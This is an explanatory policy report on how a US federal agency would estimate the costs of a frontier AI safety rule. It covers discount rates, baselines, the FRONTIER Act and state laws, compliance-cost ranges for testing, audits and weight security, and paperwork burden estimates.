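# The cost of a federal frontier AI safety rule: compliance, delay and forgone benefits

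## What counts as a cost when a federal agency analyses a frontier AI rule?

A regulatory impact analysis sets out the costs and benefits that a US federal agency expects from a proposed rule and from the alternatives to it. Agencies write them for large rules in areas such as air pollution, vehicle safety and food labelling. No agency appears to have completed one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which are trained by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If Congress passes one of the bills now before it, some agency will probably have to. The analysis would first count what these frontier developers spend on testing, security and reports. It would also have to cover costs that are much harder to price: later model releases, ground lost to China, new firms that never start, and gains in growth and health that people receive late or not at all.

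### From statute to courtroom

An agency can regulate only where a statute gives it the power. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and direct that official to write rules through the ordinary process of public notice and comment (section 553 of title 5). Agency staff would draft the rule and its analysis, then send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules under President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866.

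OIRA staff circulate the draft to other departments, question the analysis and negotiate changes, but they rarely reject a rule outright. The agency then publishes the proposal, takes public comments, revises the text, sends it through OIRA again and issues the final rule. Companies that the rule harms can then sue, and a court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious". Judges applying that standard mostly check that the agency gave a reason for each choice, and seldom redo its calculations.

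Executive Order 12866 requires a full analysis only for rules that would have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or that would materially harm a sector, competition or jobs. President Biden's Executive Order 14094 raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and some commentary still uses that figure. President Trump has since revoked that order, as the Economic Policy Institute records in *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*, so the original $100 million threshold applies. A frontier AI rule would not have to be very demanding to reach it. Spread over 15 developers, $100 million is less than $7 million each per year, and the effect includes delayed products as well as compliance spending.

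Time could be a bigger obstacle than the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days from enactment for three sets of rules. OIRA may take up to 90 days to review a draft, and Executive Order 12866 recommends at least 60 days for public comment. Using all of that time would leave about a month to write the rule, answer the comments and go through OIRA a second time. The Under Secretary responsible would also hold a post that does not yet exist. OIRA can move faster, but according to the National Law Review, the White House budget office (OMB) introduced its presumptive 28-day and 14-day reviews for deregulatory actions, so new duties for developers would not qualify. An Under Secretary who met the deadline would probably publish a thin analysis.

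How much the analysis would matter to the decision depends on the statute. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) gives the example of the Clean Air Act, which directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards on grounds other than a comparison of industry's costs with monetised health benefits. The duty to compare costs and benefits comes from executive orders. The FRONTIER Act's rulemaking section prescribes the section 553 procedure and also does not itself require a cost-benefit analysis of the rules, so that duty would come from the White House.

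The bill contains a cost-benefit test for individual models, which is separate from the regulatory impact analysis of a rule. Outside assessors would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The two tests can give different results, because a model might do far more good than harm while the rule governing it costs more than the harm it prevents.

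### The guidance and the discount rate

Agencies follow Circular A-4, OMB's guidance on regulatory analysis. The 2003 version applies in December 2026, because the January 2025 order that requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one also directed OMB to withdraw the 2023 revision and reinstate the older text. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still argues for an update in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). No new version seems to have appeared.

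Readers may confuse this guidance with Circular A-94, a related document on federal programmes. OMB's director restored the 1992 text of A-94 in April 2025 (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). OMB updates the circular's appendix of interest rates every year, and says in the memorandum containing the latest update that the rates do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB, 2026).

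The 2003 Circular A-4 sets two discount rates, 3 and 7 per cent, for converting future money into today's money. At a rate r, a cost of C dollars in year t has a present value of C / (1 + r)^t. According to the American Action Forum's comments on the 2023 draft, 3 per cent represents the "social rate of time preference", roughly how much people prefer having something now to having it later, and 7 per cent is the average pre-tax return on private capital. The lower rate suits a rule that mainly reduces consumption, and the higher rate suits one that mainly displaces investment. A frontier AI rule would do some of both, so an agency would report its results at both rates.

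Costs rarely fall evenly over time, so agencies also restate them as an *annualised cost*, the equal yearly amount with the same present value. Over n years the formula is:

annualised cost = present value × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Suppose a developer spends $100 million upfront to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Over ten years, the annualised cost is about $11.7 million at a 3 per cent discount rate and $14.2 million at 7 per cent.

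If the same rule prevents $1 billion of damage in year ten, that benefit is worth $744 million today at 3 per cent but only $508 million at 7 per cent. The higher rate therefore counts twice against a rule that costs money early and prevents harm late. It also reduces the present value of any economic growth that the rule would have held back in the distant future, which favours the rule. The 2023 revision had a default rate of 2 per cent, as Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and at that rate the prevented damage would be worth $820 million. So the return to the 2003 text changes the estimated net benefits of AI safety rules, by an amount that depends on when people expect the harm to come.

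For rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more, the 2003 circular also calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty, which usually means giving ranges and probabilities rather than a single best guess. A frontier AI rule could well reach that threshold once the agency counts the cost of delay.

### Whose benefits, whose costs

An analysis of a federal AI rule counts the benefits of AI that the rule delays or prevents as costs, and the harms from AI that it prevents as benefits. If the rule holds back a model that would have helped chemists find a drug, and the drug reaches patients six months late as a result, the delay is a cost of the rule, which economists call a *forgone benefit*. If testing under the rule catches a dangerous capability and prevents a cyberattack, the damage avoided is a benefit of the rule. A claim such as "the benefits are speculative" can therefore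 have opposite meanings, depending on whether the speaker is referring to the benefits of the technology or of the rule.

The agency measures every cost and benefit against the *baseline*, which is what would happen without the rule. Developers already test their models, partly by choice and partly because of state laws in California and (from January 2027) New York, which Tam describes in *United States*. Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on testing its models for help with biological weapons, and the rule requires a programme that costs $26 million. The *incremental cost* is $6 million. The company's lobbyists may well quote the full $26 million, so an analyst has to subtract the $20 million the company would spend anyway.

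The choice of baseline is awkward when the statute itself imposes many of the requirements. The FRONTIER Act would directly require a large developer to publish a written safety framework within a year of enactment. Compared with a world in which the Act has already passed, the Commerce Department's rule would add rather little cost, so its analysis could make a burdensome regime look almost free. For rules that largely restate what a statute already requires, the 2003 circular's remedy is to use a baseline from before the statute. Anyone comparing two cost estimates for a frontier AI rule should probably check first which baseline each one uses.

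*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative use of the resources a rule takes up. If a safety researcher spends March writing an incident report, she loses a month of research. Analysts usually value that month at her pay plus benefits and overheads. This estimate is reasonable for most jobs but perhaps too low for a specialist whom the company could not easily replace. Computing power also has an opportunity cost, because chips that run safety tests cannot serve customers at the same time.

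A *transfer* moves money from one party to another without using anything up, so it is not a cost to society as a whole. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, large developers would pay fees to fund a federal register of developers. The time officials spend running the register is a cost to society, but the fees are a transfer that covers it, and an analysis that added the two together would count the same hours twice. Fines are also transfers. When a delayed developer loses sales to a rival, much of the loss is a transfer between the two companies, though customers who would have preferred the delayed model are worse off.

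In an essay that Speck (2026) excerpts in *Leiserson & Bryant*, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that tax and transfer rules, which mostly move money around, should be exempt from the cost-benefit analysis that OIRA requires. Their objection has little force for a frontier AI rule, because fees would be a minor item and the serious questions concern real resources, delay and harm.

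### What Congress has on the table

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most developed federal proposal. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of any lower tiers.

| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties at that tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | Public report at or before each new or substantially modified release; report of a critical safety incident within 72 hours |
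| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit of compliance; registration and fee; summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

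Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That is fair for the upper tiers, but the lowest tier has no revenue test, so a young firm with one very large training run would have to file reports.

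The bill's important feature for costs is that it requires no waiting period or approval, so a developer could publish its report on the day of release. Delay would come mainly from the developer's own caution, or from assessors who could not keep up. The exception is an emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the order could last 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one, and could be renewed only on a fresh finding.

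Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only one further step, referral to two committees the same day. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that a co-sponsor was seeking a committee markup in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the floor in December. There was no sign of a hearing or a vote by the start of December.

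*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would extend incident reporting and add audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. As introduced in July, the bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead keep the more protective state laws and override the weaker ones, though no bill text had followed a week later (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). An agency could claim a saving under the July text because developers would answer to one regime instead of several, but much of that saving would disappear under the November outline.

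Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties close to the FRONTIER Act's: risk tests, published safety plans, reports on new models, incident reports and regular outside reviews. The policy framework behind the draft would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other agency could act. Forced delays would presumably be rarer than if the Secretary could act alone. The bill would regulate Anthropic itself, which is a reason to read its terms closely but not evidence that they are too soft.

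Other proposals would cost more, or at least impose different kinds of costs. The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists. Nearly all the cost of a pause of unknown length would be forgone benefits rather than compliance spending.

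Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put the margins at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. An AI safety law would still face obstacles, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, and Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. The National Law Review expects hearings and document requests to come first and calls gridlock "a real possibility", but notes that the 60-vote hurdle favours bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. If one became law in the next two years, the Trump administration's OIRA would review the resulting rules.

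### The reference rule

Because there is no final statute, there is no actual rule to cost. The worked examples in later sections therefore use an invented rule, called the reference rule. Most of its duties come from the bills above. Every item below is an assumption, not an agency's estimate.

- The rule covers 15 US developers, 5 of them very large.
- Each developer must publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities before release, undergo a yearly outside assessment, protect its model weights and report incidents.
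- The analysis runs for ten years, at discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent.
- Each major release comes out zero, one or three months later than it would have without the rule.

The 15 and the 5 are guesses at the size of the industry. Holding them fixed for a decade is a simplification, because more companies will cross any fixed computing threshold as chips improve, unless the agency raises it, as the FRONTIER Act would permit. There are three delay cases because nobody knows the right figure. A delay of zero fits a law with no waiting period. Three months is about as long as a final emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would last. Applying that delay to every major release is deliberately pessimistic, since an emergency order would apply to one model at a time.

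Under these assumptions, each extra $1 million a year that the rule costs the average developer adds $15 million a year across the industry. Over ten years, that has a present value of about $128 million at a 3 per cent discount rate, or $105 million at 7 per cent. The cost of delay can't be scaled this simply, because the cost of a lost month depends on what the model would have done in it.

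## What would developers have to spend to comply?

A developer complying with the reference rule would spend mainly on staff to test models and write reports, outsiders to check the work, and engineers to protect the model weights from theft. Some of these costs stay about the same however many models the company releases, and others recur with each model. Published prices are scarce and mostly date from 2021 to 2023, when frontier models cost much less to build.

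### Pricing each task

Capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The most detailed public breakdown of what this work costs seems to be The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo the non-profit wrote while EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The group estimated the cost of complying with the strictest text then under discussion, the European Parliament's Article 28b. It assumed five extra staff per model: three operations and legal officers at €200,000 a year each, and two researchers at €424,906 each, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job advertisement.

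The group estimated that testing a model trained with 10^24 computing operations would take three months of that team's time, which costs about €362,500. It assumed the work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in training computation, so testing a model at 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, would cost about €644,000. On these assumptions, a developer would pay again for every model, but a hundredfold increase in computation would raise the cost of testing by only 78 per cent.

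These figures cover salaries only. Testing also takes computing power, especially when testers give a model tasks that take hours and repeat each one many times. The cost of that computing power depends on the number of repeats and on how expensive the model is to run. Developers do not seem to publish this cost.

The Future Society assumed that outside assessors would charge $3,000 a day and spend ten expert-days on each month of assessment, with one month for a routine assessment and three for a cutting-edge model. It added a flat €30,000 for support costs and the time of one and a half of the developer's staff to help the assessors. It also assumed that developers would fail and have to repeat 10 per cent of assessments at 10^24 operations and 90 per cent at 10^26. The total is about €101,000 to €410,000 per model. In a three-month assessment, the developer's staff cost more than the assessors'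 daily fees.

A yearly audit of a whole company would probably take more than thirty expert-days. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such an audit as an outside check of a developer's systems, practices and safety claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The fee would depend on how many models and internal controls the auditor has to examine, and on how many qualified auditors are available. No frontier developer appears to have published a fee for such an audit.

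Security for model weights could easily be the largest expense. In a 2024 report, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, described five levels of protection, from defence against amateurs to defence against the most capable states. The cost depends heavily on which level a rule requires, and there seems to be no public estimate of what any level would cost a frontier developer. Most of the cost is fixed because the same access controls on data centres and networks protect all of a company's models, although each new site adds to it.

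Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, which gives one indication of scale. Assuming each costs $600,000 a year in pay and overheads, together they cost $90 million a year. Only part of that goes to securing model weights, and Anthropic made the move by choice, so it belongs in the baseline of spending that would happen without the rule.

Incident monitoring is also mostly a fixed cost. Somebody has to watch for trouble at all hours and decide quickly whether an event meets the legal definition of an incident. Few incidents should need reporting. Under the New York State Legislature's text of the RAISE Act, for example, the theft of model weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Monitoring therefore costs much more than reporting, and federal paperwork estimates, which count burden hours, would include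 only part of the monitoring cost.

A developer pays to write a safety framework once and update it each year, but it pays for a new model report with every release. The Future Society estimated a flat €360,000 per model for documents and a *quality management system*, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure it follows the rules. The documents account for only €20,000 to €30,000 of this. A company needs only one quality management system for all its models, so the estimate is probably too high for a developer with several releases a year.

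Legal review costs more when a rule is vague or when several governments have their own versions. Published figures are of little help. *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), by the consultancy Frontier Economics, puts the one-off cost of reading and understanding a new AI rule at £160 per product and omits it from its model as negligible. A frontier developer's lawyers would cost far more. They would want to check every public statement about risk, since New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

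Government also has to spend money. California's Department of Justice expected SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and then $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That is about $250,000 per post. But the estimate may predate the final bill, because the same numbers appear in the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), which analysed the July 2025 version. That version required yearly audits from 2030 and sent incident reports to the Attorney General.

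Legislators later removed the audits and sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. According to the California State Assembly, other amendments narrowed several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. So legislators cast the final vote with a cost estimate for an earlier, more demanding version of the bill. The analysts also reported $2.5 million for planning a public computing cluster, which should not count as a cost of the safety duties because it is unrelated to supervising developers.

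### What developers must do already

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 phases in from the same month. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The table follows the comparison in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, with details from the New York text and the California analyses.

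| Duty in the reference rule | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Capability tests before release | Large developers follow their own framework and publish a summary of results | Same | Same |
| Yearly outside assessment | No | No | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Protection of model weights | Large developers describe and follow their own practices | Same | Same, from 2028 |
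| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

For a company that already complies in California and New York, Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois duties, apart from the audit, to require "only modest adjustments". A federal version of the same duties should require similarly small changes. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored California's SB 53, calls that law's requirements minimal compared with what large companies already do voluntarily. The group was campaigning for the bill, but New York's legislature also found that the major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. These developers also publish system cards, which are long reports on a new model's abilities and risks. New York accepts a system card as a model report if it contains the required information, so a federal model report might add a few pages to what developers already write.

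Tests and security are different, because the state laws let developers set their own standards. A developer must explain how it looks for dangerous capabilities and protects its weights, and must then do what it says. A federal rule that accepted the same promises would add very little cost. If the rule instead set a minimum level of security or a fixed list of tests, any company that fell short would have to pay to comply.

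How much a company would have to add to its spending also depends on the testing it already does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine laws, proposals and commitments, quotes a 2025 finding by the Future of Life Institute that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism. Some of the other four may have run tests without reporting them. For any that had not, complying with a federal testing duty would mostly require new spending.

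The baseline is lowest for a well-funded developer with little revenue. The states would require only a basic model report and incident reports until its revenue passed $500 million a year, while the FRONTIER Act's middle tier would require a framework and a yearly audit. Nearly all of its federal costs would therefore be incremental.

It is also unclear how many companies the state laws cover. CSIS, using estimates that the research group Epoch AI had published by May 2026, counts only three models above 10^26 operations, from xAI and OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because the New York law also counts computation used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, which outsiders can rarely measure. An agency that could demand the totals would be better able to tell which companies are already covered.

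EU rules also add to the baseline. The AI Act requires model evaluation, risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they cannot find suitable experts. An American company that sells in Europe and has signed the code would do much of the reference rule's testing anyway.

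The baseline has to cover ten years, though, and companies can weaken their voluntary policies at any time. Suppose a developer would have halved its testing team in 2030 to save money. The federal rule would force it to keep spending that money, so the rule's costs and benefits would both be larger than if the developer had kept the team voluntarily. An analyst who assumes that today's voluntary policies will continue will understate both.

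### One rule instead of three

A federal rule that replaced state laws would end some existing spending, and an agency would subtract that spending from the rule's cost. If a developer spends $600,000 a year on filings in three states and one set of federal filings would cost $400,000, the rule's incremental cost is minus $200,000 a year.

The state laws duplicate one another. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's alert, notes that California and New York set different deadlines for incident reports. A company must therefore run two procedures or use the shorter deadline everywhere. New York also requires a registration statement every two years, and Illinois requires one every year. Both states will charge large developers for the cost of their offices, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*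 notes that California has no such charge. The charges are transfers, but a single federal office could save some of the hours that officials in three states would spend on the same incident.

I doubt that the total would be large.

The saving is small because the three laws are so alike that a company can use most of the same documents for all of them, and because the state offices are small. Trahan's November outline would reduce the saving further.

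Developers could get some relief even without federal pre-emption. Illinois will treat a developer as compliant if it meets a federal standard that the state has judged equivalent. New York offers this only for incident reports, and still requires a copy of each one.

### Three estimates from Europe

The Future Society's prices add up to about €0.8 million for a model at 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one at 10^26. The group put these costs at 1.34 per cent and 0.07 per cent of the total investment in each model, called them negligible, and recommended stricter rules than the negotiators were considering. These percentages depend on the unusual choice to count the full purchase price of the chips in total investment. For GPT-4, that meant about 25,000 processors and a total investment of €457 million.

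Many analysts instead count only the share of the chips' life that a training run uses up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the figure of $41 million for GPT-4's training run in Epoch AI's database. The memo's compliance cost for GPT-4, roughly €1 million, is 2.7 per cent of that, twelve times the 0.22 per cent in the memo. The Future Society defends counting the full cost of the chips because a company has to raise that money before it can train anything. That is true, but the company can also use the chips for later models and for paying customers, so charging all of them to one model understates the relative cost of compliance.

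Spending on frontier models has also grown. In December 2023 the group counted no private model above 10^26 operations. The 2025 paper quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that frontier models would cost about $1 billion each to train in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion in the next generation. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of spending over three years, about twenty times the memo's figure for GPT-4. If compliance costs had not changed, they would now be a tiny share of developers' spending. But they have probably risen too, because there are more dangerous capabilities to test for. The memo is therefore more useful for its list of tasks and prices than for its percentages.

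Much higher numbers come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act, which dealt mainly with "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than with frontier models. Two estimates of compliance costs from the debate around it are still cited, one of up to €400,000 per system and the other of up to 17 per cent. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the first to Koh and colleagues (2024) and the second to Laurer and colleagues (2021). It describes the 17 per cent as a share of a system's total expense, whereas *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes it as an overhead on top of development costs, which would make it 14.5 per cent of the total.

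Both figures are upper limits. The €400,000 also looks more like a cost per company than a cost per system. According to The Future Society, the Commission's assessment put a quality management system at about €330,000, and a company that already has one, or that sells several AI systems, does not pay this again for each system. The 17 per cent can't be applied to frontier AI either. If €400,000 is 17 per cent of a system's cost, the whole system costs about €2.4 million. The same percentage of the memo's €2 billion model would be €339 million, about 240 times the cost The Future Society reached by adding up the tasks.

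Frontier Economics built its model for the UK government to compare a central AI regulator with changes to existing sector regulators. It took the hours of work from the study behind the Commission's assessment and applied British wages, so its results do not independently confirm the European numbers. It estimated that compliance under a central regulator would cost £28,252 to £33,906 a year for each high-risk product. It then assumed that small, medium and large firms sell two, five and ten products, which gives about £68,000 a year for a small firm and £283,000 for a large one. Because the study did not explain its assumption that 10 per cent of firms would be high-risk, Frontier Economics made its own estimate for each sector.

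Frontier Economics also modelled how firms would react. In its model, firms pass half of the compliance cost on to customers, and each £1 of higher prices reduces the industry's revenue by 50p. Firms that can't cover the rest of the cost from a 10 per cent profit margin leave the market, and the others cut research. Frontier Economics says it had no good evidence for several of these assumptions. It found that banning products would reduce the value of the AI market far more than compliance costs would.

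An American agency could follow the same sequence but would have to count costs differently. Frontier Economics treats compliance costs that firms absorb out of profits as a transfer, similar to a tax. In a US analysis they would be real costs, because compliance uses up engineers' time.

### Will AI do the compliance work?

Compliance costs could fall as AI improves. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, whose two authors place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, argues that future systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Its examples include running safety tests, searching a model for weaknesses, parts of cybersecurity, drafting transparency reports, following changes in the law and writing to regulators. The paper argues that forecasts that ignore this will overstate the cost of regulation. It draws a comparison with the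 Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, whose costs came out well below the first estimates, largely because renewable energy became cheaper.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* claims that people working by hand could not keep future AI systems compliant at the necessary speed and scale, even with unlimited money. If that is right, companies will have to automate compliance, and a ten-year projection of today's staff costs assumes a way of complying that no company will use.

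The saving depends on how fast costs fall. If a task becomes 20 per cent cheaper every year, its annualised cost over ten years is about half of its first-year cost, at either discount rate. But the saving doesn't apply to everything in the reference rule. AI agents cannot guard a data centre, some tests need human experts, and Illinois requires a lead auditor to sign the audit report. If a rule makes a developer wait a fixed number of months, software cannot shorten the wait. A regulator may also not trust one model's safety tests of a closely related model enough to accept them. And when tests become cheaper, regulators may ask for more of them.

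The paper proposes putting the idea into law through an *automatability trigger*, under which a duty would take effect only once an official finds that software can do the work accurately and cheaply. In its example, the Secretary of Commerce would have to identify a test for dangerous biological abilities that is wrong no more than 1 per cent of the time and costs no more than $10,000 per model. This caps the cost of compliance, but the paper acknowledges that the dangerous models might arrive before the cheap test does. A trigger therefore seems better suited to reports and record-keeping than to weight security, because someone could steal a model before the duty takes effect, and the theft could not be undone.

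### A range for the reference rule

The estimate below covers all 15 developers and counts only incremental costs. It assumes 25 major releases a year, three from each of the five very large developers and one from each of the other ten. It also assumes that a specialist costs $600,000 a year, the top salary in The Future Society's memo plus about 30 per cent for benefits and overheads. Prices from the memo are in dollars, at its own exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro.

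In the low case, the rule accepts the methods that developers already use, and the five very large companies pay only for some writing and legal advice. In the high case, the rule sets demanding standards that none of the 15 yet meets. The quantities in the last column are assumptions, and so are the prices unless the table names a source.

| Cost | Low ($m a year) | High ($m a year) | Assumptions |
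|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for capability tests | 7 | 75 | Low: 10 releases at The Future Society's $0.7m. High: 25 releases, each needing ten specialists for six months |
| Computing for tests | 1 | 50 | Low: $0.1m for each of 10 releases. High: $2m for each of 25 |
| Outside assessment | 4 | 70 | Low: The Future Society's $0.44m for each of the ten smaller developers. High: $10m for each very large developer, $2m for each of the others |
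| Weight security | 10 | 281 | Low: $1m for each of the ten smaller developers. High: 50 specialists and $100m upfront at each very large developer, ten specialists at each of the others |
| Incident monitoring | 3 | 54 | Low: half a specialist at each of the ten smaller developers. High: a rota of six at all 15 |
| Framework and model reports | 3 | 10 | Low: $0.2m per developer. High: The Future Society's $0.39m for each of 25 releases |
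| Legal review | 3 | 30 | $0.2m or $2m per developer |
| Government | 10 | 50 | 40 or 200 posts at $250,000, the average in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses |
| Total | 41 | 620 | No saving from replaced state laws |

The upfront security spending is annualised over ten years at 7 per cent. At 3 per cent, the high total would be about $607 million. Over the decade, the present value is roughly $0.3 billion in the low case and $4 billion to $5 billion in the high case. If staff tests, monitoring, reports and legal work became 20 per cent cheaper every year, the annualised totals would fall to about $33 million and $535 million.

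The high total is 15 times the low one, and most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how demanding the rule is and how much of the work developers would do without it. Securing model weights alone makes up 45 per cent of the high case. An agency could narrow the range more by deciding which attackers developers must be able to keep out than by collecting better data on what reports cost.

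Compliance spending in the low case is well under the $100 million threshold for a full analysis, although even a short delay to releases could put the rule over that threshold. In the high case, a very large developer would pay about $76 million a year, which is 2.3 per cent of the $3.3 billion a year that a company must spend on AI development to enter the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A smaller developer would pay about $19 million a year, or 5.7 per cent of yearly spending for a company that had only just reached the Act's middle tier.

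## How much paperwork would a reporting rule create?

Agencies have to estimate a rule's paperwork separately from its other costs, and one such estimate exists for frontier AI. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies training the largest models report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, worth about $0.3 million to $1.4 million depending on the wage. Trade groups called the estimate far too low. They may be right, but even at the higher wage, the reports would have to take nearly 30 times as many hours to cost as much as the $41 million low case for the reference rule.

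### How agencies count the hours

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from OMB, in practice from OIRA, before it collects information from the public. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995) defines a collection of information as identical questions, or identical duties to report, keep records or disclose, that an agency imposes on ten or more persons. A frontier AI rule might reach only about 15 companies, but the Act would apply even if it reached fewer than ten, because any reporting duty in a rule of general applicability counts as involving ten or more. Duties to publish count too, so the Act would cover a requirement that developers post safety frameworks on their own websites, even if no official receives a copy.

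The usual formulas are simple. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, describes the elements:

burden hours = respondents × responses per year × hours per response

cost of time = burden hours × hourly cost of the staff who do the work

If 15 companies each file four reports a year and each report takes 20 hours, the burden is 1,200 hours a year. At $100 an hour, that time costs $120,000. Agencies list spending on equipment and record storage separately.

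An agency can leave work that companies would do in the normal course of business out of its estimate of the paperwork burden, if it shows that the work is usual and customary. It can also leave out information that a state already requires, but only if it shows that the state would require it without the federal rule. The official burden of a federal report that repeats what California and New York require could therefore be close to zero.

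The agency normally invites public comment for 60 days, then sends its request to OIRA and allows another 30 days for comment. A notice proposing a new rule can replace the first round. OIRA can approve a collection for up to three years and gives it a control number. Nobody can be penalised for failing to respond to a collection that lacks one. The Niskanen Center (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that public comment causes long delays and rarely improves anything. It says OIRA's review can cut a lot of needless work, but only for a small share of collections.

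### Where the 5,000 hours came from

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required the department to collect the information under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president survey industries that matter to national defence.

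A training run of more than 10^26 operations would have triggered a report, and so would building or acquiring a computing cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster at that limit would finish a 10^26-operation training run in under twelve days.

Each quarter, a company would email the bureau a list of any such activities it planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions about the training, the ownership and protection of the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to supply anything missing and seven days to clarify anything unclear. If it then had nothing more to report, it would still have to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters.

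The bureau estimated 5,000 hours a year across "all new respondents" and said that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It did not break the hours down by task or by company. The estimate is about 333 hours a year each for 15 companies, or 83 a quarter, and 1,000 hours a year each for five. The bureau presumably had the upper end of the range in mind, since the total would be zero hours if no companies had to report.

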